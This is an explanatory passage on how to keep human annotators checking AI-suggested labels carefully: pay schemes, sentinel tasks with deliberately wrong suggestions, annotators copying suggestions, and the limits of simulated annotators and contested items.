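Even a careful annotator has little reason to check an AI that is almost always right. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) models this as a choice of effort. The AI is wrong with probability p, and an annotator who puts in effort e, from 0 to 1, catches a mistake with probability e. In the paper's simplest example, this effort costs the annotator e²/2.

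If the developer pays R for each correct answer, effort adds Rpe to the expected pay. The annotator does best by choosing e = Rp. To get an effort of 0.8, the developer has to pay 8 units per correct answer when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and 80 when it is wrong 1% of the time. Yin and colleagues prove that any payment based only on accuracy has to grow without limit as the AI approaches perfection, although under some schemes it grows more slowly than under this one.

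Ordinary spot checks have the same problem, because the AI is right on most of the items checked. The proposed remedy is to add sentinel tasks, in which the AI's suggestion is deliberately wrong and the developer already knows the right answer. If a share ρ of the tasks are sentinels and each correct answer to one earns a bonus b, the best effort is

e = ρb.

The AI's accuracy no longer appears in the formula. With 10% sentinels and a bonus of 8, the effort is 0.8 and the expected bonus is 0.1 × 8 × 0.8 = 0.64 units per task.

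A developer can make sentinels by altering AI answers or by reusing old mistakes that people have already corrected. Old mistakes are harder to recognize as sentinels because the AI really made them, but a developer may not have many. Sentinels also use annotation time without providing new labels.

In experiments by Yin and colleagues, combining sentinels with active sampling cut the cost of equally precise estimates by about 80% on survey data and 70% on protein data. The workers were simulated and followed the effort formula exactly, so achieving these savings in practice depends on people responding to bonuses as the model assumes.

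Schroeder and colleagues' results suggest that more effort would not prevent all copying. The workers who saw suggestions spent at least as long on each item and failed no more attention checks, yet they adopted most of the suggested labels. A bonus can reward people for checking more carefully but may not stop a plausible suggestion from changing their judgment. Sentinels also need a known right answer, which many preference comparisons don't have.

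### What simulated annotators leave out

RLTHF and the TikTok study's active learning runs used stored labels to answer queries, and many of the preference experiments used reward models. Simulated annotators like these let researchers repeat an experiment many times, but they answer instantly, don't improve with practice and can't copy a suggestion. In Jain and colleagues' study, by contrast, the individual accuracy of real annotators working without help rose from 75.1% to 82.7% between the first and last rounds.

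Stored labels can also be wrong on the very items that a selection rule chooses. For *Digital Guardians* (2025), a study of hate speech in comments on German newspaper sites, people rechecked 314 test labels that differed from GPT-4o's and sided with GPT-4o in about 64% of cases. A simulation that used the stored labels in place of these human checks would have counted all 314 as corrections to GPT-4o, including the roughly 200 that people rejected. Rechecking only the disagreements is also biased, because it misses any mistake that GPT-4o shares with the stored labels.

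Disagreement can make selected items much more expensive to label than a simulation suggests. Suppose annotators make independent mistakes on a yes-or-no question. If two of them agree 90% of the time, each gives the prevailing answer about 95% of the time. If they agree 62.5% of the time, as they might on a contested topic, each gives it only 75% of the time. The contested item then needs a majority vote of nine people to be as reliable as one person's answer on the easier item.

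At that rate, checking 6% of a dataset would take 54% as many judgments as labeling every item once. If the difficult items also took twice as long to read, there would be no saving. This is a pessimistic case, because training can tolerate some wrong labels and not every selected item is contested. But a method that only halves the number of labels loses its entire saving once the selected items take twice as long.
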